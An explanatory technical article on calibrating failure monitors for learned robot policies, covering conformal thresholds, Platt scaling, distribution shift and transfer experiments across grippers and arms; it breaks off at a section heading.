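# Calibrating robot confidence for each deployment setting, and versioning the policy, encoder, calibrator and threshold together

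## Confidence scores, calibrators and thresholds in a robot that can stop or ask

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot actions. Engineers usually train it on recordings of successful demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network that relates pictures to text, so the policy also takes a written instruction such as "put the cups in the box". Such policies handle a wide range of tasks, but they can fail abruptly when the scene differs from their training data. Developers therefore add a monitor that scores each attempt in progress. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or asks for help.

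Engineers set the threshold from trial runs, and its error rates hold only under similar conditions. A moved camera, a new kind of cup or a retrained policy can change those error rates. Calibrating for a deployment setting means fitting the monitor on trials from that setting. Versioning means recording which parts engineers tested together, so that nobody replaces one part and keeps a threshold set for the old one.

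### From a camera image to a decision

Suppose a robot arm puts cups in a box and can continue, stop or call a person at any moment. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first observation to success or failure. Partway through a rollout, the gripper is closing on the rim of a cup. The camera delivers an image, the joint sensors give the arm's position, and the instruction has not changed.

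The encoder is the part of the model that turns these inputs into internal features, a long list of numbers. The rest of the policy turns the features into a short run of movements called an action chunk. The monitor also uses features, from which it computes a failure score, a raw number that is higher when failure looks more likely. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, define such a score at every step of the rollout and point out that it need not be a probability. A calibrator, a function fitted on past rollouts, converts the score into a confidence, the stated probability that this rollout will succeed. If the confidence is below a set threshold, the arm stops or calls someone; otherwise it carries out the next chunk.

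The robot can do all this between two movements. In one of the simulated set-ups of Podolinsky and colleagues, the policy issued actions in chunks of eight at 20 actions per second, so each chunk lasted 400 milliseconds. Computing a chunk took 54 milliseconds and scoring it took 0.12 milliseconds, so the score was ready before the arm moved.

### How VLAConf builds its score

One such system, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), freezes the policy, so fitting the monitor changes none of the policy's parameters. At each step it averages the image features and the instruction features separately, and adds the robot's own state, such as the gripper opening and hand position. The robot state helps because an image can look normal even when the gripper has closed on nothing.

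The score measures how rarely successful demonstrations passed through a similar state. To compute it, Huang and colleagues assign every recorded step a random list of 64 coin flips, each +1 or −1, and train a small network to predict the list from the features. Because the flips are random, the best the network can do for a state that occurred n times is output the average of its n lists, and the average of many coin flips is close to zero. The expected square of each entry in that average is 1/n, which is 1 for a state that occurred once and 0.01 for a state that occurred a hundred times. The failure score is the squared length of the output, so it is large for rare states and small for common ones. Because similar states share the network's parameters, n is an effective count rather than a literal one.

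The network also receives the step number, since an open gripper is normal before the grasp but a bad sign after the lift. Huang and colleagues score the rollout so far by taking either the running mean or the maximum of the step scores. A single bad step keeps the maximum high until the end of the rollout, whereas the mean dilutes it.

This approach assumes that, at a given phase of the task, a state that resembles more of the successful demonstrations is more likely to lead to success. Huang and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that the policy learned by imitating those same demonstrations. That is plausible, but a state can also be rare in the demonstrations only because no demonstrator happened to put a cup there, and the arm may still handle it well.

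Huang and colleagues tested a handoff in which low confidence passes control once to a frozen expert for up to four action chunks, after which the original policy resumes. In the cup example, a person would be the expert. To choose which rollouts got help, they ranked complete recorded rollouts by their highest risk score and took roughly the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A working robot would instead need a threshold it could apply live, because it has to decide before the rollout is over. The experiment gives evidence on whether the confidence score picks out the right rollouts, but doesn't show where to set the threshold in advance.

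### Calibrated confidence and Platt scaling

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a perfectly calibrated robot policy by the condition

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1,

where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Among all attempts with a reported confidence of 80 per cent, 80 per cent should succeed. The condition concerns groups of attempts; a single attempt simply succeeds or fails.

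A raw failure score has no such meaning. Platt scaling is a common way to give it one. It passes the raw number x through an S-shaped curve,

g(x) = σ(αx + β), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engineers choose α and β on held-out rollouts with known outcomes, so as to minimise the negative log-likelihood, −Σ [y log g(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(x))]. This sum grows very fast when a confident prediction turns out wrong. The score in VLAConf rises with risk, so Huang and colleagues flip the sign and use σ(−αu + β) with α ≥ 0, where u is the score of the rollout so far. In their comparison on π0.5, a VLA that outputs continuous movements, they fitted these two numbers on 50 of the 500 rollouts in each group of tasks, with both successes and failures among the 50, and they fitted them afresh for each altered test suite.

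Suppose the fit for the cup arm gives α = 4 and β = 3. A score of 0.2 then becomes a confidence of 0.90, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.65, and a score of 1.0 becomes 0.27. Confidence always falls as the score rises, so the calibrator never changes which of two rollouts looks riskier, and stopping below a confidence of 0.5 is the same rule as stopping above a score of 0.75. The calibrator also doesn't affect the arm's movements, as Zollo and Zemel note. It gives people a number they can weigh against costs. If a broken cup costs ten times as much as a call, and the person who comes always prevents the breakage, calling costs less on average whenever the chance of failure is above one in ten. The arm should therefore call when confidence falls below 0.9, which happens as soon as the score passes 0.2.

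Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. A robot arm that succeeds nine times in ten and reports 0.9 confidence on every attempt is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which attempts will fail.

### False alarms and missed failures

A threshold can cause two kinds of error, which a table of counts shows separately. The counts here are invented and cover 200 attempts by the cup arm.

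| | Would have succeeded | Would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 8 | 30 |
| Monitor raises no alarm | 152 | 10 |

The false-alarm rate, the share of would-be successes that the monitor stops, is 8 of 160, or 5 per cent. The missed-failure rate, the share of failing rollouts that it lets through, is 10 of 40, or 25 per cent. Together they form the threshold's operating point. Lowering the threshold on the failure score moves rollouts from the bottom row to the top, which reduces missed failures but increases false alarms.

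The columns use "would have" because stopping the arm prevents engineers from seeing how the attempt would have ended. To fill in the table, they run the monitor during trials and record its alarms without acting on them.

An alarm in the upper right cell counts as correct even if it sounds after the cup has hit the floor, too late to prevent the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also count early detections, which are alarms that sound no later than the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over.

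An operator cannot tell from either rate how far to trust an alarm. In the table, 30 of 38 alarms are right, or 79 per cent. If only 5 per cent of attempts were going to fail and both error rates stayed the same, Bayes' rule implies that 44 per cent of alarms would be right, so more than half the time the person on call would walk over for a false alarm.

### Setting a threshold from successful rollouts alone

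VLAConf needs labelled failures for its calibrator. Failures can be expensive or dangerous to collect, and many monitors do without them. They skip the calibrator and put a threshold directly on the failure score by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a held-out sample into a guaranteed error rate. In its simplest form the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n successful rollouts that played no part in training the policy or the score. These are the calibration set.
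2. Note the highest failure score that each of them reached.
3. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate δ and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Sort the n highest scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the arm never stops.

With 20 rollouts and δ = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − δ) is 18.9 and k is 19, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 20 scores.

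The guarantee follows from ranking the highest score of a new successful rollout among the 20 old scores. If all 21 arose under the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 21 ranks. It triggers an alarm only if it exceeds the 19th smallest old score, which means it has rank 20 or 21. The chance of that is 2 in 21, about 9.5 per cent, and ties can only lower it. In general, the probability that a new successful rollout triggers an alarm at any point is at most δ.

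The threshold is set from the highest score of each rollout because the arm checks its score at every step, and a threshold that is rarely crossed at any one step may still be crossed often over a whole rollout. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compare several kinds of threshold and state that their bound covers a constant threshold on the highest score, but not one that takes a separate quantile at each time step. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile without the "n + 1" correction, and so treats its error level as approximate. For the cup arm, the plain quantile would be the 18th smallest score, and the false-alarm probability could reach 3 in 21, or 14 per cent.

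The argument that the ranks are equally likely assumes exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of random variables exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though they are not independent. For the arm, this means that calibration and deployment rollouts could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. If the calibration rollouts all used paper cups and the new one uses a glass, the order carries information and the ranks are no longer equally likely. The argument needs no other assumption, so the bound holds even if the policy is poor and the score is crude.

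The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as Agia (2026) stresses in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation on monitoring such policies. With δ = 0.1 and 20 rollouts per set, about one set in fourteen yields a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 20 per cent. Consistent with this, Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on tasks that were also in the calibration set, thresholds from this rule met the false-alarm target in only 57 to 71 per cent of 14 runs, though the test sets were small enough that chance could account for some of the misses.

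### Why the guarantee leaves missed failures open

The procedure uses no failed rollouts, so the scores that failures produce don't affect it. If engineers replaced the failure score with a random number drawn once per rollout, the rule would still give the promised false-alarm rate of about 9.5 per cent, but the monitor would also stop only about 9.5 per cent of failures. A good score catches far more, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, so engineers have to measure it on rollouts that fail.

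Small calibration sets can make the problem worse. With 20 successful rollouts and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the highest score among them. If the robot nearly dropped a cup in one of those rollouts, that rollout's high score could become the threshold for all later runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports this effect on real robots with the same settings. A single outlier could raise the threshold sharply, and some detectors then caught few failures on some tasks. The false-alarm guarantee still held, since a higher threshold only makes false alarms rarer.

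Agia et al. and Römer et al. both say that their guarantees cover only false alarms, and that a bound on missed failures would need failure data or further assumptions. Podolinsky et al. list four earlier failure detectors for VLAs and similar policies, all of which have a guarantee on false alarms but not on missed failures. Their own method adds failed rollouts to the calibration set and tests each candidate threshold against targets for both false alarms and missed failures. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of their 14 runs, depending on the target, even with 92 to 120 failures in each calibration set.

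### Deployment regimes, and uncertainty inside and outside them

Both designs depend on the conditions of the trials. A deployment regime is a set of operating conditions (camera, objects, instructions, robot, site) under which trials have shown that one calibration holds. For the cup arm, it might be one camera mount, one range of mugs, one wording of the instruction and one packing table.

Low confidence inside a regime differs from being outside it. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) separates a shift in the data distribution from uncertainty about where a given model is competent. A model can do badly on rare inputs even when nothing has shifted. For example, two mugs stuck together may turn up once in a hundred attempts at the usual table. The calibration still applies, so a confidence of 0.4 is valid and the arm should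 probably call someone. If somebody fits a new camera and the arm reports 0.9, it may well succeed, but no trial with that camera supports the figure.

Unfamiliar settings do not always lead to failure either. Römer and colleagues sort rollouts into four groups, by success or failure and by familiar or altered conditions, and want a score that ranks successes under altered conditions below failures under familiar ones. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also scattered. VLAConf instead measures unfamiliarity with a coin-flip score and uses a Platt curve to convert it into a chance of success. The curve is fitted to labelled rollouts, so it too is specific to the setting where they took place.

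Researchers do reuse thresholds across such boundaries. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a conformal threshold unchanged to altered versions of a simulated benchmark, and states that the guarantee covers only successful rollouts under the original conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its threshold on familiar tasks, uses it on new ones, and argues that exchangeability holds approximately there because successful rollouts produced similar scores on both. The similar scores are reasonable evidence for those tasks, but they do not establish a false-alarm rate. Unless someone bounds how far the new rollouts depart from the old, approximate exchangeability is compatible with a rate of 6 per cent or 30 per cent. Likewise, only evening trials can show whether the cup arm's regime includes the same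 table under evening light.

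## Why a threshold's error rates change when the setting changes

A conformal threshold is a high quantile of scores collected in one setting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for example, sets the threshold for a task at the 90 per cent quantile, the value that nine in ten calibration rollouts never exceed. In a new setting, the scores can be higher or lower, and the same threshold then stops a different share of rollouts, even if the policy and monitor are unchanged.

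### The gap at the threshold

Let F(s) be the probability that a successful rollout in the calibration setting keeps its highest score at or below s. For a tolerated false-alarm rate δ and a large calibration set, the threshold t lies close to the point where F(t) = 1 − δ. Let G(s) be the same probability in the new setting. The false-alarm rate there is 1 − G(t), so it exceeds δ by

F(t) − G(t).

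*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap between a promised and an actual error rate as the absolute difference between the heights of the two curves at t. Only the heights at t matter, so two settings may produce different scores among easy, low-scoring rollouts and still share a false-alarm rate. They may also agree on nearly all rollouts but have different false-alarm rates because their scores differ in the top twentieth, where the threshold lies.

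With a small calibration set, the error rate also varies by chance, even when the setting stays the same. Calafiore (2026) shows in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* that if the threshold is the highest of 20 scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds r with probability exactly (1 − r)^20. About one calibration set in eight therefore gives a true rate above 10 per cent, but only one in 400 gives a rate above 26 per cent. If the true rate at a new site is 26 per cent, an unlucky calibration sample is a poor explanation.

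A new setting can change a threshold's error rates by changing the monitor's scores or the number of steps in a rollout. VLAConf, for example, gives high scores to states that are rare in the demonstrations. A new camera mount can make every state look rare, including those from which the arm succeeds, while a tidier packing table can have the opposite effect. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold because a shift can change how fast the robot works, which makes step-by-step comparison with the calibration rollouts unreliable. But a slower rollout also has more steps at which its score can cross a constant threshold. If the steps were independent, doubling their number would raise a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to nearly 10 per cent.

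### An example with bell curves

Suppose each rollout's highest score follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for successful rollouts and 2.32 for failing ones. A threshold of 1.645 then raises false alarms on 5 per cent of successful rollouts and misses 25 per cent of failing ones, the same rates that the cup arm's monitor had in its 200 attempts.

Suppose a new camera raises every successful rollout's score by 1. Successes that would have scored above 0.645 with the old camera now trigger an alarm, and these make up 26 per cent of all successes. If the scores fall by 1 instead, only the 0.4 per cent that would have scored above 2.645 trigger one. The same calculation on the curve for failures gives the rate of missed failures.

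| Change in scores | False alarms | Missed failures | Chance that a random failure outscores a random success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 95% |
| All rise by 1 | 26% | 5% | 95% |
| All fall by 1 | 0.4% | 63% | 95% |
| Only successes rise by 1 | 26% | 25% | 82% |

When all scores shift by the same amount, the ranking within the new setting is as good as before, so engineers who check only the ranking see no problem. Moving the threshold by that amount restores both old error rates. When only the successes' scores shift, no threshold restores both. Raising the threshold to 2.645 brings false alarms back to 5 per cent but lets 63 per cent of failures through.

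The downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. The person on call walks over for far fewer false alarms, and the false-alarm rate stays within the conformal guarantee of at most 5 per cent, but the arm misses more than twice as many failures.

Detectors for language models can also keep ranking cases well while their error rates change. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fits a detector on a language model's internal activations in each of 20 subject domains, sets its threshold to give 5 per cent false alarms in that domain, and applies it to every other domain. The median false-alarm rate in the other domains was 7 per cent, but at the 95th percentile of domain pairs it was 26 to 31 per cent. The ranking measure in the last column of the table above fell only from 95.2 per cent within a domain to 94.3 per cent across domains.

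General measures of the distance between two score distributions are a weak substitute for this calculation. Xu and colleagues bound the gap using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the bell-curve example the distance is 1, and the bound allows a gap of 89 percentage points when the true gap is 21. Even at a distance of 0.01, the bound allows a gap of 9 points. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses the Wasserstein distance, but to bound the average gap over all tolerated error rates. That bound is zero when the distributions match, but when they differ, the gap at the engineers' chosen 5 per cent level can be larger than the average.

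### Different inputs, a different success rate, a different relation

Statisticians classify shifts by which probabilities stay fixed. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists covariate shift, prior probability shift (which most later work calls label shift) and concept shift among the main kinds.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, but any given input leads to success as often as before. A new packing table might have more glasses and fewer paper cups, while the arm handles each kind as well as before. The same score can still correspond to a different success rate, because the score compresses a whole scene into one number. Suppose attempts with a score of 0.6 are half paper cups, of which 90 per cent succeed, and half glasses, of which 40 per cent succeed. The right confidence for that score is 0.65. If glasses make up four-fifths of such attempts at the new table, the right confidence falls to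 0.50. The false-alarm rate can change for the same reason. If successful glasses score higher than successful paper cups, having more glasses leads to more alarms on successful attempts.

Label shift means that the success rate changes, but successes and failures each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients are ill but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. For the arm, a batch of cups with a slippery coating could cause label shift. The gripper loses its hold more often, but each slip raises the score just as before.

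In concept shift, the chance of success changes even though the input is the same. For example, a supplier might switch to a heavier cup that looks identical. The score stays low until the robot drops the cup, so a low score that used to indicate success now often precedes a failure. A software update can also break the relation between score and success.

Lipton and colleagues note that label shift suits cases where the outcome causes the observation, and covariate shift suits cases where the observation causes the outcome. A robot monitor can fit either case. A score computed from the opening image predicts a later outcome, which is closer to covariate shift, while a score computed after a cup has slipped detects the effects of a failure, which is closer to label shift. Engineers who want to rely on either assumption therefore need to know which part of the rollout their score depends on.

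### What a new success rate does to confidence

Suppose that 80 per cent of attempts succeeded in the calibration trials and that slippery cups cut this to 50 per cent. If successes and failures keep their score distributions, the threshold still raises false alarms on 5 per cent of successes and misses 25 per cent of failures, because each rate is calculated over only one kind of rollout. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove the corresponding result for conformal thresholds fitted separately to each outcome. With the slippery cups, however, 21 per cent of the attempts that finish without an alarm fail, up from 6 per cent.

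The stated confidence needs correcting. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probabilities of success and failure by the ratios of the new rates to the old ones, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

c′ = w₁c / (w₁c + w₀(1 − c)), with w₁ = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and w₀ = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

For c = 0.8, both w₁c and w₀(1 − c) equal 0.5, so a confidence of 0.8 that was correct in the trials should become c′ = 0.5. The overall success rate in the trials was also 0.8, so a rollout with that confidence had a score that was equally likely among successes and failures. The score therefore gave no information about the outcome, and the corrected confidence is the new overall success rate.

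The correction is simpler in odds, where it divides the odds of success by four. A confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 9 to 4, or 0.69. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) writes the correction this way and notes that an error in the log odds stays the same size after the correction, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For a Platt curve, the correction changes only the constant β, so the cup arm's curve, σ(−4u + 3), becomes σ(−4u + 1.61). Even a score of zero now gives a confidence of only 0.83, so if the arm should call someone whenever confidence is below 0.9, it should now call for every cup.

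Training the monitor better would not remove the need to recalibrate it for each setting. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two equally common classes and used the exact class probabilities as predictions. When they made one class four times as common as the other, those predictions became miscalibrated. By Bayes' rule, a prediction of 0.5 for the more common class should have become 0.8.

### Setting a very cautious threshold

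Engineers can set the threshold low enough to keep the rate of missed failures acceptable in every setting, but they need to know the most that the scores can fall. In the bell-curve example, if they know the scores will never fall by more than 1, they can set the threshold at 0.645 and miss at most 25 per cent of failures. The false-alarm rate is then 26 per cent in the original setting, and 64 per cent if the scores rise by 1 instead.

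In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) show that a threshold can be so cautious that it is useless. Their software marks the parts of a CT scan that belong to each of 12 organs, and a lower threshold makes it mark more. They used one collection of scans to set a threshold for each organ, so that the software would miss at most a chosen share of the organ on average, and applied the thresholds unchanged to another collection. With a limit of 5 per cent, the average share missed was over the limit for 6 of the 12 organs. When they repeated this with only 59 calibration scans, the statistical bound required wider safety margins, and typically no organ was over the limit. But for 8 of the 12 organs, the threshold was so low that the software marked everything.

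A cautious threshold works when the shift is small compared with the margin and false alarms cause little disruption. False alarms are more acceptable when they make a robot ask a question on a screen than when they make it halt a packing line.

### Using a score that does not depend on the setting

One threshold would give the same error rates everywhere if the distribution of scores for successes were the same in every setting, and likewise for failures. But a random score also meets this condition, and it can't detect failures. A useful score has to respond to signs of failure and ignore other differences between settings, so engineers have to know in advance which differences matter. For example, a monitor that ignores brightness can't warn that the arm is about to fail because it is too dark.

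Xu and colleagues work towards this goal by training a model on data from several source settings and penalising differences between the settings' score distributions. On six regression data sets, they reduced the gap between promised and actual error rates to 3.2 percentage points. Their method is for new settings that are mixtures of the source settings, so it does not cover a camera position unlike any in the training data. For robots, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds altered scenes and reworded instructions to the rollouts used to train and calibrate a failure detector, without assuming that the altered rollouts are exchangeable with the originals.

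A simpler method is to subtract each setting's average score from every score in that setting. This would exactly remove a uniform shift, but it would also hide part of a real rise in failures, because more failures also raise the average.

### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

Weighted conformal prediction reweights the old rollouts to represent the new setting. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration score a weight proportional to how likely its input is in the new setting relative to the old one. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores.

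Suppose the 20 successful calibration rollouts include 15 paper cups and 5 glasses, and successful rollouts at the new table will be half paper cups and half glasses. Each paper cup gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 and each glass gets 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the weights add up to 20. The new rollout also gets a weight, but its score is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. If the new rollout is a glass, its weight is 2 out of 22, or 9 per cent. With δ = 0.1, at most 10 per cent of the weight can be above the threshold, which leaves less than 1 per cent for the calibration scores. Even one paper cup has 3 per cent of the weight, so the threshold must be the highest of the 20 scores. The unweighted rule would have chosen the second-highest.

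If the new table had only glasses, each glass would have a weight of 4 and each paper cup a weight of 0. The new rollout would have 4 of the total weight of 24, or 17 per cent. Because this is more than δ, the threshold would be infinite and the arm would never stop. If the calibration set had contained no glasses, there would be nothing to reweight. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the two conditions formally: every input in the new setting must have been possible in the old one, and the relation between input and outcome must be the same in both.

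Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of rollouts, which by a common rule of thumb is (Σw)²/Σw². This gives 15 for the mixed table and 5 for the table with only glasses. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one rare kind of input becomes 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then computed as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

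The method works well when its conditions hold. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five inputs, and aimed for an error rate of 10 per cent. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction had an average error rate of 9.8 per cent without a shift and 17.8 per cent after they made some inputs more common. With the correct weights, the rate after the shift fell to 9.2 per cent. The weights can also come from a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones, without any outcomes from the new setting, and these weights gave an error rate of 9.0 per cent.

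A camera image has far more inputs than the five in the aerofoil experiment. A flexible classifier may tell two camera positions apart with certainty, and the weights then become zero or infinite. Even in the aerofoil experiment, one type of classifier was certain in about 2 per cent of cases, and Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its estimates. When one simple variable causes the whole shift, they suggest weighting by that variable alone. For example, if only the mix of cups has changed, engineers can weight by the kind of cup and ignore the pixels.

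Reweighting inputs does not correct for a change in the relation between input and outcome. Adhikary and colleagues therefore chose not to rely on it and used labelled scans from the new collection instead. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives a more general guarantee that holds for any fixed weights, but it loosens by a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new score distributions. To calculate the penalty, engineers would need to already know how far apart the settings are, which is what they were trying to find out.

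### Estimating the success rate without labels

The Bayes correction needs the new success rate, and Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled data. The cup arm's monitor raises an alarm in 5 per cent of successes and 75 per cent of failures. If a share q of attempts succeeds in the new setting, the share with an alarm is

a = 0.05q + 0.75(1 − q).

In the trials, q was 0.8 and a was 19 per cent. If alarms rise to 40 per cent of attempts, the equation gives q = 0.5. The method works even with a poor monitor, as long as successes and failures trigger alarms at different rates. If the rates are the same, q cannot be estimated from a.

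In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) revise the estimated class rates with each new input. Their method outperforms earlier maximum-likelihood methods on two image benchmarks but, like them, assumes that each class looks the same before and after the shift.

The bell-curve example shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of attempts still succeed, but a new camera raises all scores by 1. Alarms now sound in 26 per cent of successes and 95 per cent of failures, or 40 per cent of all attempts. That is the same alarm count as if the success rate had fallen to 50 per cent, so the correction would cut a confidence of 0.8 to 0.5 even though the arm works as well as before. Counting more alarms can't distinguish a shift in scores from a drop in the success rate, but checking the outcomes of a few dozen attempts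 usually can.

### When a threshold carries over

A threshold can still work in a new setting. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for flagging important sentences that a language model had left out of a medical summary. They allowed at most 15 per cent of true omissions to go unflagged on average, and tried each threshold on four other collections of documents. The rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5 per cent in the other. On the collections they were set for, the thresholds left only 2 to 10 per cent of omissions unflagged, so the rate could rise somewhat without exceeding the limit. Bedi and colleagues still recommend recalibration, because the transferred thresholds were inefficient and had no guarantee of meeting the limit.

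Other transfers went worse. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) scores candidate terms in biomedical texts and picks a threshold at which 95 per cent of accepted terms should be correct. On data sets left out of the fitting, its two models averaged 90 and 91 per cent, although they ranked the candidates better than a simple count of agreeing models. In the CT study, with the full calibration set and a limit of 10 per cent, 7 of 12 organs exceeded the limit on the new scans. The missed share of the duodenum rose from 6 to 30 per cent. Of the other five organs, two passed only because the software marked everything, and three passed with a useful threshold. Adhikary and colleagues call this an observed result, "not proof that control transfers".

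A threshold carried over to a new setting sometimes keeps both the false-alarm rate and the missed-failure rate within their limits, but this needs to be tested. The test needs rollouts from the new setting with known outcomes, including failures. With successful rollouts alone, the threshold would easily pass if the scores had shifted downward, even though that shift could cause it to miss more failures.

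## What experiments show for new cameras, objects, instructions and robots

A new camera or gripper can affect the policy's success rate, the monitor's scores and the error rates of an old threshold, and any of these can change without the others. Most experiments on changed settings count only successes. Some also measure how well a score ranks attempts, and very few apply an old threshold to new rollouts.

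### A new gripper, arm or base

Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, tested five publicly released VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator with tabletop tasks. All five had learned the tasks with the same robot, a Panda arm with its own gripper. Hwang and colleagues changed parts of the robot and counted successes in 120 attempts, from three starting states for each of 40 tasks.

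| Successes in 120 attempts | X-VLA | π0.5 | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
| New gripper (OnRobot 2FG7) | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| New arm (UR5e), original gripper | 106 | 88 | 37 | 99 | 98 |
| Base turned by 15° | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |

The new gripper reduced success the most. With two other industrial grippers, no policy succeeded more than 30 times, although all three grippers could lift a bowl when a fixed script moved the arm. The new arm had much less effect, except on OpenVLA, the only one of the five policies that gets no images from a wrist camera.

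A new gripper can make a policy fail because it looks different or because it handles objects differently. These causes can be tested separately in a simulator, which uses one model of each gripper for camera images and another for contact with objects. Hwang and colleagues gave the original gripper the new one's appearance, then gave the new gripper the original's appearance. When only the appearance changed, X-VLA fell from 89 successes in 100 attempts to 0, and π0.5 fell from 82 to 2. When only the physics changed, X-VLA succeeded 43 times and π0.5 35 times. The other two policies with a wrist camera were affected more by the physics. GR00T fell from 94 successes to 72 with the new appearance and to 29 with the new physics, while τ0-VLA fell from 97 to 49 and to 9.

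The separation is imperfect because the new gripper is 42 millimetres longer, which affects both the picture and the grasp. Small differences are also unreliable. With another gripper, τ0-VLA had 27 successes under the new look and 25 under the new physics, and two repeats of the experiment reversed the order.

The turned base hardly affected X-VLA because it outputs positions for the hand to reach. The other four output movements relative to the hand's current position, and a turned base sends these in the wrong direction. At 15 degrees, a movement of 20 centimetres ends about 5 centimetres off target. The turn affected π0.5 badly, partly because it carried out 50 movements before taking a new observation. With 10 at a time, it succeeded 83 times.

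Hwang and colleagues also repaired this fault without retraining. They made six short test movements, measured where the hand went, and fitted a matrix M that turns commands into displacements. If M₀ is the matrix for the original robot, sending M⁻¹M₀a instead of the command a reproduces the original movement. This raised π0.5's successes from 25 to 110 and those of the other three affected policies to between 87 and 114.

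These figures are all success rates, because Hwang and colleagues computed no failure score during the attempts and set no threshold. Success rates alone can still show that an old calibrator may be overconfident in a new setting. If engineers fit a Platt curve to the original π0.5 attempts, its average confidence on them is 90 per cent, the same as their success rate. If turning the base left the scores unchanged, the average confidence would still be 90 per cent, but only 21 per cent of attempts succeeded.

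### Checking image features before the first movement

Engineers would like to know which set-ups are risky before they run any attempts. Hwang and colleagues tested a check that needs only the first image of each attempt. They passed images from the old and new set-ups through the policy's own encoder, for 20 matched starting states, and averaged the difference in direction between the two lists of features:

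d = (1/20) Σ [1 − cos(f_new, f_old)].

The result is zero if the features point the same way in every pair. For the four policies with a wrist camera, success tended to fall more when the wrist image shifted more. The rank correlation, which is −1 when the two orderings are exact opposites, was −0.76 for X-VLA, −0.61 for τ0-VLA, −0.55 for π0.5 and −0.54 for GR00T, over 49 to 63 set-ups each. For OpenVLA, which has only the external view, it was 0.02.

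The feature shift worked less well as a pass/fail test. Hwang and colleagues chose a cut-off using all set-ups but one, then predicted whether the remaining set-up would lose a significant share of successes. The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for X-VLA, compared with 79 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. For the other four policies, always guessing the more common outcome was more accurate. On π0.5, for example, it was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the feature shift.

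The check also missed physical causes of failure. For GR00T, the gripper with new physics but the old look shifted the features by 0.002, and the new arm shifted them by 0.004. GR00T succeeded in 27 of 120 attempts with the new physics and 99 with the new arm. The first image shows the gripper before it touches anything, so it can't reveal a bad grip. A monitor that runs throughout the attempt might detect the failed grasp later, especially if it reads the gripper opening, as VLAConf does, but this experiment didn't include one. The feature shift is therefore useful for deciding which set-ups to try first, but attempts in the new set-up are still needed to determine whether it is safe.

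### A camera in a new place

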